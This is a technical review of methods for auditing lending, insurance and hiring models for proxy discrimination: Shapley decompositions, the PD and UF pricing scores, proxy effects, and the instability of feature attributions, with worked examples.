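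In the blind loan model, the postcode accounts for the entire gap of 0.72, and salary for none of it. Unlike the inspector's AUC, these contributions depend on how much weight the model gives a feature. Salary contributes 0.8 under the fair clerk and 2.4 under the lender who triples salary's weight. The contributions also show when features cancel out. In the example with f = x1 + x2, the two features contribute +1 and −1.

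Begley and colleagues found such cancellation in practice. They corrected their Adult model by training it against an adversary, a second model that predicts sex from the first model's output. This brought the model close to demographic parity, but only because sex and relationship now offset the contributions of marital status and other features, so it still did not satisfy equal treatment.

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, calculate each feature's effect on each group separately, then add a significance test for the feature's contribution. These separate effects matter when choosing a remedy. If income raises everyone's acceptance rate but raises men's more, reducing its role narrows the gap by lowering both groups' rates. If marital status helps men and hurts women, reducing its role lowers men's rate and raises women's.

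Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tested their method on the same census data that Begley and colleagues used. Most versions of the method indicated that age and working hours counted against women, while marital status counted against men. Begley and colleagues had instead found that marital status was a major contributor to the gap in men's favour. The results may differ because Amri-Jouidel and colleagues calculate a coalition's value by dropping the absent features, whereas Begley and colleagues fill them in from other people's records. Given this disagreement, an auditor should not rely on a single method to decide which group a feature counts against.

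A contribution to the gap is not by itself evidence of discrimination, since the fair clerk's 0.8 is larger than the redlining model's 0.72. Begley and colleagues address this problem with a conditional version of the method. Once someone names the resolving variables, it divides only the gap that remains among people with the same values of those variables. With salary as the resolving variable, the fair clerk's gap disappears and the postcode's 0.72 remains. Like other methods that rely on resolving variables, this version does not detect the lender who triples the weight on salary.

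### Explaining a single decision by logic

All these methods describe groups, but a rejected applicant may want to know whether a proxy affected their own rejection. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) use a logical approach that starts from an abductive explanation. This is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are, and would no longer do so if any value were removed. A program finds such a set by checking each value in turn and discarding it if the decision is still guaranteed without it.

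Their case uses a simplified version of the German Credit data, with ten yes-or-no features and gender as the protected attribute. A small neural network classified a male applicant, whom they call Yahya, as a good credit risk. Five facts were sufficient for this result: his age, savings, the length of his last loan, the purpose of the loan (a car) and his marital status (single). Gender was not among them, so the decision was unbiased by the usual standard.

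Sonna and Grastien then add background knowledge in the form of constraints that all real people satisfy. The dataset contained no single women borrowing to buy a car, so anyone who is single and wants a car loan must be a man. Yahya's explanation therefore applies only to men, and Sonna and Grastien count it as proxy discrimination. In general, a feature q is a proxy for Z if, in some context that mentions neither, the background knowledge determines Z only once the value of q is known.

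They also prove that wherever such a proxy exists, two models can give the same output for every real person even though only one of them is biased in the usual sense. The models differ only in their outputs for people who could not exist, such as a single woman with a car loan. A test that changes only an applicant's gender would therefore distinguish the models, even though the difference between them affects no real person.

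Yet Sonna and Grastien judge the decision about Yahya to be fair. They look for a counterpart explanation that covers women with the same aptitude for repaying a loan. The one they find keeps Yahya's age, savings and loan length, but replaces his marital status and loan purpose with being a woman who is not single. The model classifies such women as good risks too. Sonna and Grastien conclude that a decision may have to rely on a proxy to treat people from different groups alike when they are equally able to repay.

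The approach gives an applicant a more concrete answer than an average can, but its definition of a proxy is very strict. The postcode in the loan example would not qualify, because living in a neighbourhood where 80% of residents belong to one group does not establish a person's race with certainty. The background knowledge is also fragile, since German Credit has only 1,000 records. One unmarried woman with a car loan would have overturned the rule behind the finding against Yahya's explanation. The verdict of fairness also depends on the choice of counterpart. Someone has to judge, without being able to derive it from the data, that a single man and a woman who is not single are equally good risks when their age, savings and loan length match.

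## Measuring distance from predictions free of proxying

Comparing explanation values between groups can distinguish a redlining lender from a fair clerk only if someone first decides which features are legitimate. *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a set of prices that don't involve guessing the protected attribute Z, then measures how far an insurer's actual price is from the nearest price in that set. An auditor needs a full model to do this, but the process doesn't have to be clean.

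### The two scores

A blind price involves a guess about Z because its weights on the full model's predictions, P(z | x), differ from customer to customer. Lindholm and colleagues therefore count a price f(X) as free of proxying if it uses the same weights for everyone:

f(X) = c + Σ_z v_z · μ(X, z)

Here μ(x, z) is the full model's prediction E[Y | x, z], c is a constant, and v_z is the weight on group z. The weights are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. If c is zero and the weights sum to 1, the result is a weighted average of the predictions over the groups, which insurers can also use as a corrected price. A flat price is also free of proxying, since it is the same for everyone. A nonzero constant and weights that sum to less than 1 allow for mixtures of a flat price and an averaged one.

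The proxy discrimination score, PD, is the squared distance to the nearest such price, divided by the variance of the price under audit:

PD(f) = min over c and v of E[(f(X) − c − Σ_z v_z · μ(X, z))²] / Var(f(X))

The auditor regresses the price on the full model's predictions, one for each group, with limits on the coefficients. PD is the share of the price's variance that this regression leaves unexplained, so it lies between 0 and 1. The auditor does not need to know how the insurer calculated the price.

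A companion score, UF (for demographic unfairness), measures disparity between groups:

UF(f) = Var(E[f(X) | Z]) / Var(f(X))

UF is the share of the variance in prices that comes from differences between the groups' average prices. A UF of zero means every group pays the same on average. Demographic parity is stricter, because it also requires the spread of prices to be the same in every group.

### A worked example

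Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let P(Z = 1 | X) = X, so people with a high X mostly belong to group 1. The full price is 1/2 + X + Z. The blind price replaces Z with its expected value given X, which is X, and so equals 1/2 + 2X.

X averages 2/3 in group 1 and 1/3 in group 0, so the groups' average blind prices differ by 2/3. The variance of X is 1/12, of which 1/36 lies between the groups, so UF is 1/3.

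The full price rises by 1 for each unit of X in both groups, so a weighted sum of the two groups' prices has a slope equal to the sum of the weights, which cannot exceed 1. The blind price has a slope of 2, so the nearest proxy-free price has a slope of 1, and the difference between them has a slope of 1. PD is therefore Var(X)/Var(2X) = 1/4.

The table compares four prices that all average 1.5.

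| Price | Gap between group averages | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + 2X (blind) | 0.67 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1 + X (averaged) | 0.33 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5/4 + X/2 (half averaged, half flat) | 0.17 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3X | 1.00 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

Replacing the blind price with the averaged one halves the gap but leaves UF unchanged, because the price's total variance shrinks in the same proportion. An auditor should therefore also report the gap in money. The price 3X shows why the weights must not sum to more than 1. People with a high X, who mostly belong to group 1, pay even more under it than under the blind price, and the extra charge does not improve accuracy.

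Lindholm and colleagues state that multiplying a price by a positive number and adding a constant leaves PD unchanged. Their own example contradicts this, because 3X equals 3(1 + X) − 3, but PD is 4/9 for 3X and 0 for 1 + X. This matters because insurers add margins. A 10% loading on the price 1 + X raises its PD from 0 to 0.01/1.21, or about 0.008, although the loading has nothing to do with Z. An auditor should remove proportional loadings before calculating PD.

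In the loan example, PD distinguishes the models correctly where the tests on explanation values could not. With β0 − x1 − z as the full model and a salary variance of one, the fair clerk's formula, β0 − x1, scores 0. The blind model scores 0.36/1.36 = 0.26, but would score only 0.0001 if the postcode's coefficient were −0.01 instead of −0.6. The lender who triples the weight on salary scores 4/9. UF ranks the fair clerk and the blind model the wrong way round when salary scores average 0.4 in one group and −0.4 in the other, since it is 0.16 for the fair clerk and 0.10 for the blind model.

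The tripled salary weight also shows that PD measures more than guessing. PD rises whenever a price varies in a way that expected costs do not. A discount for owners of red cars would raise PD even if colour had no connection with claims or with Z, in which case the discount would not count as induced discrimination. Conversely, a flat price has a PD of zero, although it technically induces discrimination.

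### Dividing PD among the features

The difference between a customer's price and the nearest proxy-free price is the residual

Λ(X) = f(X) − c* − Σ_z v*_z · μ(X, z)

where the stars mark the best-fitting values. A positive residual means that the customer pays too much by this standard. To find the features responsible, Lindholm and colleagues calculate Shapley values in which a set of features S has the value

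w(S) = Var(E[Λ(X) | X_S])

which is how much of the residual's variation an analyst could predict from those features alone. Each feature's Shapley value, divided by Var(f(X)), is its contribution to PD, and the contributions sum to PD. SHAP explains one person's prediction, whereas this calculation describes a whole portfolio.

In the loan example the residual is −0.6·x2, so postcode gets all of PD if postcode and salary are independent. But the expectation is conditional, so a feature can get credit just for being correlated with another, as in conditional SHAP. If salary had a correlation of 0.5 with postcode and the residual stayed the same, salary would get an eighth of PD even though the residual doesn't depend on it.

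### Ethnicity in a motor-insurance portfolio

Lindholm and colleagues applied both scores to a large multinational insurer's data from around the turn of the century, which included 165,511 years of cover and 41,608 claims. The insurer recorded customers' ethnicity to monitor its reach but did not use it in pricing. To protect the insurer's identity, the researchers replaced the ethnic groups with random codes and hid the names of all the features except age.

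| Ethnicity code | Years of cover | Claims | Claims per year | Share at level 3 of covariate 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,317 | 5,223 | 0.365 | 17.1% |
| 2 | 3,925 | 965 | 0.246 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 14,363 | 3,354 | 0.234 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 20,240 | 5,249 | 0.259 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 112,667 | 26,817 | 0.238 | 0.6% |

Using a neural network to predict claim frequency, they compared three pricing rules:

| Price | UF | PD |
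|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Blind | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Averaged, weighted by each group's share of the portfolio | 0.0533 | 0 |

Removing the proxying lowers UF only from 0.064 to 0.053. Most of the disparity in the blind price therefore seems to come from differences in the groups' other features, which affect claims regardless of the driver's ethnicity.

A PD of 0.00277 looks negligible partly because the score uses squares. Its square root is 0.053, so a typical deviation from the nearest proxy-free price is about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. In the first version of the paper, which has the same title, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) tested how changing the predictions affects the score. Adding 0.02 claims a year to the full model's predictions for group 1, or 5.5% of that group's claim rate, nearly doubled PD to 0.00531. Subtracting 0.04 brought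 it close to its minimum of about 0.001. They conclude that the observed value is practically significant. The test shows that PD responds to realistic differences in claims, but PD is still small after it nearly doubles.

The largest residuals for individual customers were about 0.06 claims a year, in a portfolio that averages 0.25. They were concentrated among drivers in group 1, particularly those aged 20 to 40, and shrank towards zero after age 60. An average over the whole portfolio hides this pattern because group 1 accounts for less than a tenth of the cover.

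Lindholm and colleagues also calculated PD separately for each age and ethnicity, and found a sharp peak for group 1 at around age 20. These values are harder to interpret. Prices vary less within a small group, which reduces the denominator and tends to raise PD. The calculation also fits a new constant for each group, so the constant would absorb an overcharge that was the same for all 20-year-olds in group 1, and PD would not include it.

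Covariate 17 was the main source of proxying, both by its Shapley value and by how much of the residual it predicted alone. This may be because roughly two-thirds of the drivers at level 3 of this covariate, weighted by years of cover, belonged to group 1, which the table of groups shows also had by far the highest claim rate. Age contributed only moderately. Since the covariate's name is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether an insurer has a good reason to use it.

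Covariates 11 and 18 had negative Shapley values, but the formula does not allow negative contributions. Learning one more feature can never reduce the variance of the expected residual, so w(S) never falls when the set grows. The negative values must come from the approximation, which used a second neural network to estimate w(S) for the many possible sets. They therefore do not show that these features mitigate proxy discrimination, although Lindholm and colleagues interpret them that way and Mahony repeats the claim in the university's announcement, *New research could deliver fairer insurance deals for customers*. Some features may still reduce proxying, but an analyst would have to show this by refitting the models without them.

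Few insurers could repeat the study today because, as Mahony notes, companies often ask customers their sex but generally do not collect their ethnicity. In earlier work, the same researchers trained a network that needs Z for only some of the policies.

### Splitting a feature's effect in two

PD summarises a portfolio in one number. Abootalebi and colleagues instead ask how much of a feature's effect on a blind price comes from the guess about Z. They write the blind price as a function of two profiles:

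ν(x, x′) = Σ_z μ(x, z) · P(z | x′)

The profile x determines the expected costs for each group, and x′ determines the guess about which group the customer belongs to. When the two profiles are the same, ν is the blind price. The direct effect of a feature is the slope of ν when the feature changes only in x, and the proxy effect is the slope when it changes only in x′. Together they equal the slope of the blind price. With two groups,

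proxy effect of x_i = [μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)] · ∂P(Z = 1 | x)/∂x_i

so a feature has a proxy effect only if it helps to predict Z and the groups' expected costs differ. In the uniform example, ν(x, x′) = 1/2 + x + x′. The direct and proxy effects are both 1, and together they give the blind price's slope of 2.

Comparing regressions with and without Z, as in the test for substitution, gives the same answer here. The coefficient of X falls from 2 to 1 when the regression includes Z, and the difference is the proxy effect. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats such a shift as direct evidence of proxying. In 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission used the same logic to investigate whether credit-based insurance scores acted as proxies for race and neighbourhood income.

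Abootalebi and colleagues tested their method on two insurance portfolios, with gender as the protected attribute. In the first, the motor portfolio, age only weakly predicted gender. With the other features fixed, women's expected claims were about 33% lower than men's. Older policyholders were less likely to be women, so the proxy effect of age raised prices, but it was much smaller than the direct effect at every age. At the portfolio's average share of women, 37%, the published coefficients imply that the proxy effect adds only about 0.09% to the price for each extra year of age.

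They then reassigned the genders at random so that age predicted gender about ten times as strongly. The proxy effects also became about ten times larger, though the direct effects still dominated. To find customers who might need attention, they looked for those whose price changed by more than 1% per year of age and whose proxy effect was more than 20% of the direct effect. In the real data, proxy effects were relatively large mainly where the price barely changed with age. In the altered data, some customers exceeded both thresholds.

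The second portfolio had 172,559 records and eleven categorical features with hidden names. Slopes are not defined for categories, so Abootalebi and colleagues converted the features into 65 numerical coordinates. For a change from one category to another, they added up the direct and proxy effects along a straight line between the old and new coordinates. Women's expected claim rate was 7.7% higher than that of otherwise similar men, and a classifier could predict gender from the other features with an AUC of 0.62.

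They took 1,000 policyholders and changed one category at a time. The median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium, compared with 0.24% for the median proxy effect, and 95% of the proxy effects were below 1.11%. They point out that such a result is useful to an insurer because it shows that expensive changes to pricing are unnecessary. Neither portfolio provides much evidence about ethnicity, which may be easier to infer or more strongly related to claims.

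In the second portfolio, category X4E had direct and proxy effects in opposite directions. Customers in this category made fewer claims than otherwise similar customers, but they were also more likely to be women, who made slightly more claims. Inferring gender from the category therefore cancelled part of the discount they would have received for making fewer claims.

### When proxying weakens a feature's influence

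PD can miss proxying of this kind. Lindholm and colleagues extend the uniform example with a parameter a, which sets how strongly X predicts Z:

P(Z = 1 | X = x) = (1 − a)/2 + a·x

The full price is still 1/2 + X + Z, so the blind price becomes 1 − a/2 + (1 + a)X. The original example has a = 1. When a is negative, people with a high X are less likely to belong to the more expensive group.

| a | Blind price | Direct effect | Proxy effect | UF | PD |
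|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 + 2X | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 + 1.5X | 1 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1 + X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.25 + 0.5X | 1 | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0 |

With a = −0.5, a customer with X = 0 has a 75% chance of belonging to group 1. That probability raises the price from 1 under the averaged price to 1.25 under the blind price. Someone in group 0 with the same X pays the extra 0.25 too. At X = 1, the group probabilities lower the price from 2 to 1.75. Yet PD is zero, and Lindholm and colleagues conclude that there is no proxy discrimination.

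They reason that an insurer could have reached the same price innocently. The price is exactly half the averaged price plus half a flat price of 1.5, and neither involves a guess about Z. PD depends only on the price, not on how the insurer arrived at it, so it is the same for an insurer that deliberately softened its prices and one that inferred its customers' group. This limitation is reasonable if the auditor sees only the prices, but a score of zero is misleading if the auditor knows that the price comes from a blind model.

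In 2024, Lindholm and colleagues proved a condition for when this happens. Suppose the full price is g(X) + h(Z). The best-fitting weights sum to 1 only if g(X) and h(Z) are not negatively correlated. PD then captures the whole proxy component of the blind price. If they are negatively correlated, the weights shrink and absorb some of that component. In the example, the weights absorb all of it because there is only one feature. With several features, PD would usually understate the proxying rather than miss it completely.

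For blind prices, Lindholm and colleagues mention a stricter version that sets c to zero and requires the weights to sum to 1. It detects the problem, but its scale is awkward. With a = −0.5 the score rises from 0 to 1, and with a = −0.75 it is 9, because the proxy component varies much more than the price.

Keeping the sign of each customer's deviation avoids this difficulty. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, subtract the averaged price from the blind price and call the difference proxy vulnerability. With a = −0.5 it is 0.25 − 0.5X, so it shows both the overcharge at X = 0 and the discount at X = 1. For two groups, they also calculate the weight on group 1 that would reproduce a given price:

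implied propensity = [f(x) − μ(x, 0)] / [μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)]

For a blind price, this equals P(Z = 1 | x), and for an averaged price, it is the same for everyone. For the price 3X in the original example, it runs from −0.5 to 1.5. A value below 0 or above 1 means that the price is not between the two groups' expected costs.

Côté and colleagues applied these measures to about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017, with a low credit score as the protected attribute. Most customers would have received a small discount from proxying, but a minority would have paid much more. The worst affected were inexperienced drivers without property insurance, who made up 1.6% of the portfolio. Their median overcharge was $70 a year, against average losses of $540. Of these drivers, 82% had low credit scores, compared with 38% of all customers. As with the young drivers in group 1, a portfolio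 average would have hidden the effect on them.

### What the full model has to get right

All these measures treat the full model's predictions as each group's true costs. Côté and colleagues assume that there are no unmeasured confounders or selection bias, that the insurer has recorded the permitted features without error, and that it knows Z for everyone. Suppose that women drive fewer miles than men and that mileage alone determines claims, but the insurer has not recorded it. The full model will attribute the difference in claims to sex. If occupation helps to predict both sex and mileage, the measures will then count some of its legitimate use in predicting mileage as proxying for sex.

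An insurer that already includes Z in its cost estimates could use those estimates as the full model. Côté and colleagues warn that biases in the estimates might then go undetected, and suggest fitting a separate model to the claims data as a safeguard. They also train the blind model to reproduce the full model's predictions instead of the raw claims, so differences between the two models are less likely to be noise.

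Biased labels cause a more serious problem. Suppose a loan officer redlines openly and charges β0 − x1 − 0.6·x2, whatever the applicant's race. A full model trained on the officer's records reproduces this formula and gives race no weight, and the blind model is identical, so its PD is zero and the postcode has no proxy effect. Yet the postcode's coefficient is −0.6, whereas the fair clerk's is 0. This is the same change that occurred when the blind model learned from the clerk who added a surcharge for race. PD can detect proxying that begins when a developer leaves out Z, but not proxying already present in the original decisions.

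## How far explanation values can be trusted

Proxies exist because features are correlated, and correlation also makes explanation values less reliable. When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either one with almost no loss of accuracy. Chance, such as which records were in the training data, may then determine which feature gets more weight.

Suppose a lender's past rates averaged β0 − 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, where x1 is income and x2 is the postcode score, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Training on different samples might produce these two models:

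- Model A, which leans on income: β0 − 0.7·x1 − 0.3·x2
- Model B, which leans on postcode: β0 − 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2

Each model's mean squared error exceeds the minimum by 0.2² × Var(x1 − x2) = 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the models are equally accurate and close to the best possible. But if the features are normally distributed, the average absolute SHAP value is 0.56 for income and 0.24 for postcode in model A, and the reverse in model B, so an auditor using these values will conclude that income matters more in model A and postcode matters more in model B.

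Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. With n training records, noise of variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between the features, the difference between the two fitted coefficients has variance 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)). For 100 records and σ² = 1, its standard deviation is 0.14 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.45 if their correlation is 0.9.

### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general theorem about this problem. They write φ_j(f) for the importance of feature j in model f, which could be its average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties that a ranking of features might have:

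- Faithful: it puts feature j above feature k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- Complete: it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives more importance to j and another gives more to k. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after a statisticians' term for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The argument takes four steps:

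1. Take a model f that gives more importance to j, and a model f′ that gives more to k.
2. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other. Suppose it puts j above k.
3. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for f′.
4. But f′ gives more importance to k, so the ranking is not faithful to f′. If the ranking had put k first, it would not have been faithful to f.

Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They acknowledge that the proof is simple. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often its assumption holds.

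The coin-flip result needs the stronger assumption of symmetry. Suppose that swapping features j and k would leave the distribution of the data unchanged, and that the training procedure has no built-in preference for either. Then for every model that favours j, there is an equally accurate and equally likely model that favours k. Exact ties almost never happen, so each order has a probability of one half. Ranking the two features from a single trained model is therefore no better than tossing a coin, and two separately trained models will disagree on the order half the time.

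Caraker and colleagues apply this to audits. If one feature is a proxy and the other is not, an auditor who flags a model whenever the proxy ranks higher will flag it half the time.

This result concerns the order of the features, not whether the proxy has any influence. If a fair clerk would have ignored the postcode, models A and B both induce discrimination through it, and an auditor who compared either model with the clean process would find it. Chance would determine only the size of the influence, and so whether it exceeded a threshold such as 0.4.

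### How often the order changes

A ranking of correlated features is unstable only if the features are also about equally important, as Caraker and colleagues found when they retrained models on real data. In 32,581 records from LendingClub, three pairs of features were correlated, one of them at 0.86, but one feature in each pair clearly mattered more, so no pair changed order. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of size had a correlation of 0.98 and almost equal importance. Their order had a flip rate of 48% across 50 models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

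Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features had a flip rate above 10%. In a separate comparison, 10 of the 91 feature pairs in the Adult census data were unstable, as were 47 of the 190 pairs in German Credit.

It is less clear how far apart the true effects of two features must be for their order to be reliable. In one experiment with a correlation of 0.9, features whose true effects differed by 0.2 had a flip rate of 48%. In a second experiment with the same correlation and difference, the flip rate was zero.

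Unstable rankings matter to rejected loan applicants because American lenders must tell them the main reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the rejected applicants, the top reason depended on the model.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains many models and averages each feature's importance across them. Equally important features are then roughly tied. The analyst reports the tie instead of forcing an order, so in the theorem's terms DASH gives up completeness to get stability.

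The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. If Δ is the true difference in importance and s is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model, keeping the chance of a wrong order below 5% takes about

M = 2.71·s²/Δ²

models. That is 11 models if s is twice Δ, and 68 if it is five times Δ.

Caraker and colleagues generally recommend 25 models, but the breast cancer pair still had a flip rate of 30% with 25. They report a rate of zero with 50, probably because they trained only 50 models in total and so had only one average of 50, with no other to compare it with. Their formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models.

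Averaging importance across models does not help a regulator who must judge the one model in use. Averaging models A and B gives income and postcode an importance of 0.40 each, which describes neither model. For an applicant with an income score of +1 and a postcode score of −1, model A charges 0.4 less than the base rate and model B charges 0.4 more. If the lender uses model B, the regulator needs that model's own coefficients to explain the higher rate.

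Caraker and colleagues accept this distinction. They note that a fixed model's ranking is reproducible, and that the instability appears when someone retrains the model or compares it with others. For questions about a particular deployed model, they advise reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability. Averaging is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what a lender's training procedure tends to produce, for example when the lender retrains every month.

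Other models can still matter to a case against the deployed one. Suppose the two groups' average scores are ±0.4 for income and ±0.6 for postcode. The gap between the groups' average rates is then 0.92 under model A and 1.08 under model B. If the lender faced a rule like the one in *Ricci* about refusing less harmful alternatives, a challenger could cite model A as such an alternative.

### Sensitivity to feature coding

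Even for a single model, a feature's reported importance can depend on how the analyst codes it. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using 2018 census records from Virginia. They trained boosted decision trees to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 (46,144 records) or had public health insurance (25,524 records).

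For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of magnitude 0.99. Hwang and colleagues then grouped ages into 12 bands of equal width and represented each band by its median age. The magnitude fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place, although the model had not changed.

In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model each time they regrouped the ages. Age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's feature-importance rankings, which are long because each category of a feature such as occupation has its own column. When age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Recoding race had similar effects. Reducing race to two categories lowered its average importance in the income model, whichever group the researchers separated from the rest. In the insurance data, putting White and Black people in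 the same category brought the importance of race close to zero.

When a model is retrained on age bands, a lower explanation value for age can be accurate, because the model has less information about age and may rely on it less. If the model has not changed, its reliance on age is the same and the lower value is misleading. An auditor should therefore calculate explanations from exactly the inputs that the deployed model receives.

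Developers can also deliberately make explanations look harmless. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that explanations calculated after training cannot certify a model as fair.

### Can explanations identify biased decisions?

A more direct test is to find decisions that a protected attribute changed, then check whether explanation values can be used to identify them. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, ran this test on a logistic regression that was trained on Adult and stood in for a hiring system. A high predicted income counted as advancing to the next stage. The model used education, weekly hours, type of employer, sex, race and whether the person was 40 or older.

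For each of 14,653 test records, Barach reset sex, race and age to the values of a privileged group and scored the person again. The reset changed 8.0% of the decisions. Barach then used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to compare how well four signals identified the changed decisions.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Protected inputs' share of the total attribution | 0.265 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
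| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.883 |
| Size of the change in score after the reset | 0.963 |

The share of attribution did worse than chance because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose applicants need a score of 3 to advance. One applicant gets 0.5 for qualifications and −1 from the protected inputs, which make up 67% of the total absolute attribution. This applicant would be well short of 3 even without the penalty. Another applicant gets 3.5 for qualifications and −1 from the protected inputs. The protected share is only 22%, but the penalty causes the rejection. Applicants need strong qualifications to get close to the threshold, and strong qualifications make the protected share smaller.

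The signal that failed was a share, so the result does not show that the SHAP values themselves were wrong. But the raw values would not have distinguished these two applicants either, since the protected inputs contribute −1 to both. An auditor also has to look at the threshold to tell whether an influence changed a decision.

The score of 0.963 is less impressive than it looks. Barach defined a changed decision by the same reset that produces the change in score, so the two were bound to agree closely. The direction of the changes is also odd, because resetting people to a privileged group's values should seldom hurt them. The reset turned 7.1% of all decisions from advances into rejections and only 0.9% from rejections into advances. One possible reason is that Barach treats people aged 40 or older as disadvantaged, although older people generally earn more.

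The change in score could still help an employer decide which cases to review. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes found 55% of the applicants who did not advance because of the protected inputs. Choosing cases by group membership found 6% of them.

### The hate speech study

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested explanation methods on language models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They used two collections of comments, five models and 16 variants of methods that score how much each word contributed to the label. The comments mentioned a race, gender or religion, and they recorded the largest absolute score among the words identifying the group. They then replaced those words with another group's and measured how much the model's predicted probability changed.

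Explanations detected biased predictions fairly well. The best methods either measured the effect of deleting a word or used the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's internal representation. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, was one of the 16 variants, but Wang and colleagues did not single it out as one of the best.

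One test ranked 4,000 predictions about race from the model Qwen3-4B by their gradient scores. Swapping the group words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. Asking a language model to judge which predictions were biased worked less well. GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399 predictions, whose probabilities changed by an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of its own predictions, and their average change was 0.065 points.

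Explanations were a poor guide to choosing the fairest model. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of BERT and four of Qwen3-4B, a larger language model, most of which they had modified to reduce bias. No explanation method ranked the versions as reliably as swapping the group words in a validation set, which ranked the Qwen versions perfectly. The researchers suggest that reducing bias also alters a model's explanation scores, making scores harder to compare between models than within one model. This could also affect measurements of induced discrimination, which require comparing models.

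Explanations were more useful as a training signal. Wang and colleagues penalised models when explanations gave high scores to group words. This consistently narrowed the gap between groups in how often the model missed toxic comments, usually with little loss of accuracy. After this training, most of the gradient-size and word-deletion methods could still detect biased predictions. Methods based on attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words, became much less reliable, especially if the penalty had also used attention. An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the method that the developer used in training. In a study with human participants, Wang and colleagues also found that explanation-based signals can help people audit a model for fairness.

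Neither this study nor the hiring audit tested whether explanations can find proxies. Barach's model took sex and race as inputs, and the language models read words that named the group. In both studies, the researchers measured bias by changing that information directly. Changing an applicant's race would have no effect on a loan model that doesn't take race as an input, so an auditor would have to identify the postcode as a possible proxy before running a similar test.

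### Three kinds of failure

An explanation value may misdescribe the model if the auditor recodes the inputs, draws too small a background sample, or uses conditional SHAP, which can credit a feature that the model ignores. These errors can distort every measure built on Shapley values, including comparisons with a reference model, the group test on explanations, and the division of a gap among features. Dividing PD among features requires explanation values, although calculating PD itself does not.

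An auditor can check for this failure by changing an input and rerunning the model, or by repeating the calculation. Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network 20 times with different background samples. With samples of 50 records, 11% of feature pairs had an unstable order, compared with 4% for samples of 200. When they retrained the network instead, 87% of the pairs were unstable.

That last figure mostly reflects a different failure, where the value is right for this model but would differ in an equally good one. A finding about the deployed model's behaviour still stands, but measures that compare that model with a second trained one are less secure, because part of the difference between the two may be due to chance. Suppose a lender uses model B, and the auditor's full model gives race no weight and happens to match model A. Leaving out race then appears to raise postcode's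 average absolute SHAP value from 0.24 to 0.56. PD is 0.033, over ten times the value that Lindholm and colleagues found for blind prices in their motor portfolio, although race did not cause the difference between the two models.

Averaging helps here if the auditor applies it only to the reference, by training the full model many times and comparing the deployed model with the average. This problem affects the group test on explanations less. The test ignores the weights in a linear model, so models A and B would get the same result, though a model that kept only one of the two features could get a different one.

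A value can also be accurate and stable without indicating whether the influence it measures is legal. When Barach reversed all the decisions that the reset had changed, women's rate of advancing rose from 8% to 45% of men's. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which are correlated with the protected attributes, and calls this proxy leakage. But an employer may have good reasons to consider education, and education's SHAP value would be the same whether or not a court accepted those reasons.

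The group test and the division of a gap among features are the most vulnerable to this failure, since both can flag a fair clerk's use of salary as redlining. PD does not correct the influence each feature gained from the records, and neither do comparisons that use a full model in place of the clean process. A comparison with the clean process itself is the least vulnerable, because someone must first decide how much influence each feature should have.

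## Averaging a full model over the protected attribute

One way to keep a model from shifting weight onto proxies is to include the protected attribute Z in training, so that no proxy has to stand in for it, and to remove its influence afterwards. The method has two steps:

1. Train a full model ŷ(x, z) on the permitted features and Z, with no fairness constraint.
2. For each new applicant, run the model once for every possible value of Z, and average the results using fixed weights π(z) that sum to 1.

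The prediction is

ŷ_π(x) = Σ_z ŷ(x, z) · π(z)

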